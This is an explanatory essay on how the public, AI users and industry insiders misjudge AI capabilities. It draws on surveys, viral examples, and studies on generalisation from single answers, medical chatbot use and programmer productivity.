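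Some people who use a leading model still have modest views of what AI can do. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* reports a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, but its figures don't support its headline. About 33 per cent thought AI could handle 30 to 60 per cent of their tasks, 14 per cent said 60 to 90 per cent, and 4 per cent said it could do their entire job. So about half thought AI could handle at least 30 per cent of their work, and only 18 per cent put the share at 60 per cent or more.

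### What people share

In March 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generation to ChatGPT, and people began turning photographs of their families and pets into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. According to OpenAI, 130 million users made more than 700 million pictures in the first week.

These pictures barely tested the ability that Marcus and Alexander were arguing about. The photograph already showed where everyone stood, so the generator mostly had to keep that arrangement and change the style. The same generator failed on Marcus's caption describing five characters, where it had to work out the arrangement from words.

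The Ghibli pictures had no clear effect on how much people had heard about AI. The share of Americans who told Pew they had heard a lot about it rose by seven points every year, from 26 per cent in 2022 to 33 in 2023, 40 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, the year of the pictures. The pictures may still have changed what people thought AI was good at, which this question did not cover.

Failures spread just as easily. In May 2024, Google's search summaries recommended putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off, apparently because of an old joke on the forum Reddit. That summer, people also shared conversations in which chatbots miscounted the letter *r* in "strawberry". A language model receives the word as one or a few tokens rather than as ten letters, so it can count the letters only if it has learned how those tokens are spelled. The miscount was therefore little evidence of whether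 the model could reason.

Some of the voice-mode clips Karpathy had in mind show more serious mistakes. In one, someone asks whether to walk or drive to the car wash, and the assistant gets it wrong, even though the car has to be there. This looks like the lack of common sense that sceptics have complained about for decades, and blaming it on an old model does not rule out similar mistakes in newer ones.

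With so many users, clips of both impressive and absurd answers are certain to circulate. A service that answers a billion questions a day and gives an absurd answer to one in a million will produce a thousand absurd answers every day. People will share the funniest, and a viewer can't tell from them whether the rate is one in a million or one in ten.

### Results that only specialists can assess

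In 2022 anyone could see that DALL-E 2's pictures were better than those of the year before, but nobody can tell by looking that 17.4 million lines of Lean prove the Riemann hypothesis. Most people don't know what the hypothesis says, so they have to take mathematicians' word that it matters and that the checking programs are sound.

Trust of this kind is reasonable now, but people had some reason to withhold it earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI staff mistook published solutions to Erdős's problems for new ones. A reader might understandably have ignored the next few announcements of mathematical breakthroughs, but would have been out of date a year later.

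Some of the evidence is not public. VandeHei and Allen point out that the leading laboratories work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, and have early training data on later ones months in advance. Their staff also see what happens when a company reorganises around AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was producing more code per person and closing more sales per salesperson. Even employees in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

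An hour of an agent's work varies in value, and an agent can spend many hours on something useless. The figures for code and sales are better evidence, though a fast-growing company also sells more for other reasons. Still, employees who supervise agents all day have seen AI do things that people who only read search summaries have not seen.

### From one answer to the next

People rarely test a model thoroughly before deciding what to use it for. They see a few answers and guess how it will do on other questions. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed participants a question and whether a person or a language model had answered it correctly, then asked whether the same person or model would answer another correctly. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements on 79 tasks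 from two large benchmarks.

Participants guessed consistently enough that a program could learn to predict their guesses. They were fairly good at predicting how another person would do, but much worse at predicting how a language model would. Wrong answers changed their expectations of a model more than right answers did.

The researchers then compared the guesses with what the models got right. When mistakes were heavily penalized, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have chosen to give them. To see how, suppose a user has 100 tasks, each right answer gains 1 point, and each wrong answer the user relies on loses 10.

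| | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it would get right out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Where its mistakes are | Where the user doesn't expect them | Mostly where the user expects them |
| Tasks the user gives it | 100 | 50 |
| Right and wrong answers on those tasks | 90 right, 10 wrong | 49 right, 1 wrong |
| Points | 90 − 100 = −10 | 49 − 10 = 39 |

If a wrong answer deducted only 1 point, the strong model would outscore the weaker one 80 to 48. The problem is therefore that people rely on better models in the wrong places when the stakes are high, not that these models are worse in general.

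Judging overall ability from a single answer works quite well with people, because their mental abilities tend to go together. An adult who can't count the letters in "strawberry" is unlikely to be able to do calculus. A language model that fails at the counting may still be able to do calculus, so the same inference leads people to expect far too little of it. It can also lead them to expect far too much. Someone who sees a chatbot explain a difficult point of law may assume that it can also do the simpler job of citing real cases. Several lawyers have got into trouble with judges for submitting cases that chatbots made up.

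The study used GPT-4 and other models that are now long out of date, and it mostly used short questions with definite answers. People who use the same model every day may learn where it fails, which the participants had no chance to do. But a new model comes out every few months and makes different mistakes, so some of what people learn no longer applies.

### Where the public expects too much

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate.

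The same people may underestimate what a model knows and overestimate how much it will help them. In Pew's February survey, 20 per cent of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested how well this works. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do. Some could consult a language model, while others used whatever they normally would.

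On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but the people who consulted them did so in less than 35 per cent, no better than people without a model. Many users left out important symptoms or could not tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are better at prompting users for missing details. Still, the gap was so large that an expert who knew only the models' test scores would have misjudged their usefulness as badly as a patient who trusted every answer.

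The public may also expect too much of the economy. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, and the typical American's answers implied growth of 5.4 per cent in 2030, compared with a US average of about 2 per cent a year this century. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic modeled what AI could do by 2030*, the typical respondent's answers imply an economy roughly 10 per cent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. Respondents did not predict growth rates themselves, so these results depend on Anthropic's model as well as their answers. The public looks sceptical mainly in comparison with Anthropic's staff, whose answers implied growth of 17.1 per cent.

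### Whether insiders see more clearly

In the comparison of forecasts up to October 2026, AI researchers and the heads of AI companies both predicted the speed of progress more accurately than the public did. But people with a financial interest in optimism would have looked accurate in any period when progress was fast.

Insiders also differ in their expectations. Most researchers in the AAAI's 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, while 91 per cent of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery within four years. These opinions are compatible, but they are hardly a single view. VandeHei and Allen describe employees who watch AI improve all day and discuss it with like-minded people in the evenings. These employees have more information than the public, but fewer people around them who would correct their mistakes.

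People who use AI every day can still misjudge how much it helps. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to save 24 per cent of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR later thought that programmers had probably become faster with AI. By then, many were unwilling to do tasks without it, which made a fair comparison difficult. Fifty-nine per cent of Anthropic's staff said that AI cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, but they were also estimating, so the trial is still a reason to treat that figure with caution.

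Being an expert in AI also doesn't make someone an expert in the work that AI might take over. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award, said people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Programs did become very good at finding many kinds of abnormality in scans, but ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Hinton was right that image recognition would improve quickly, but radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, compare them with the patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors.
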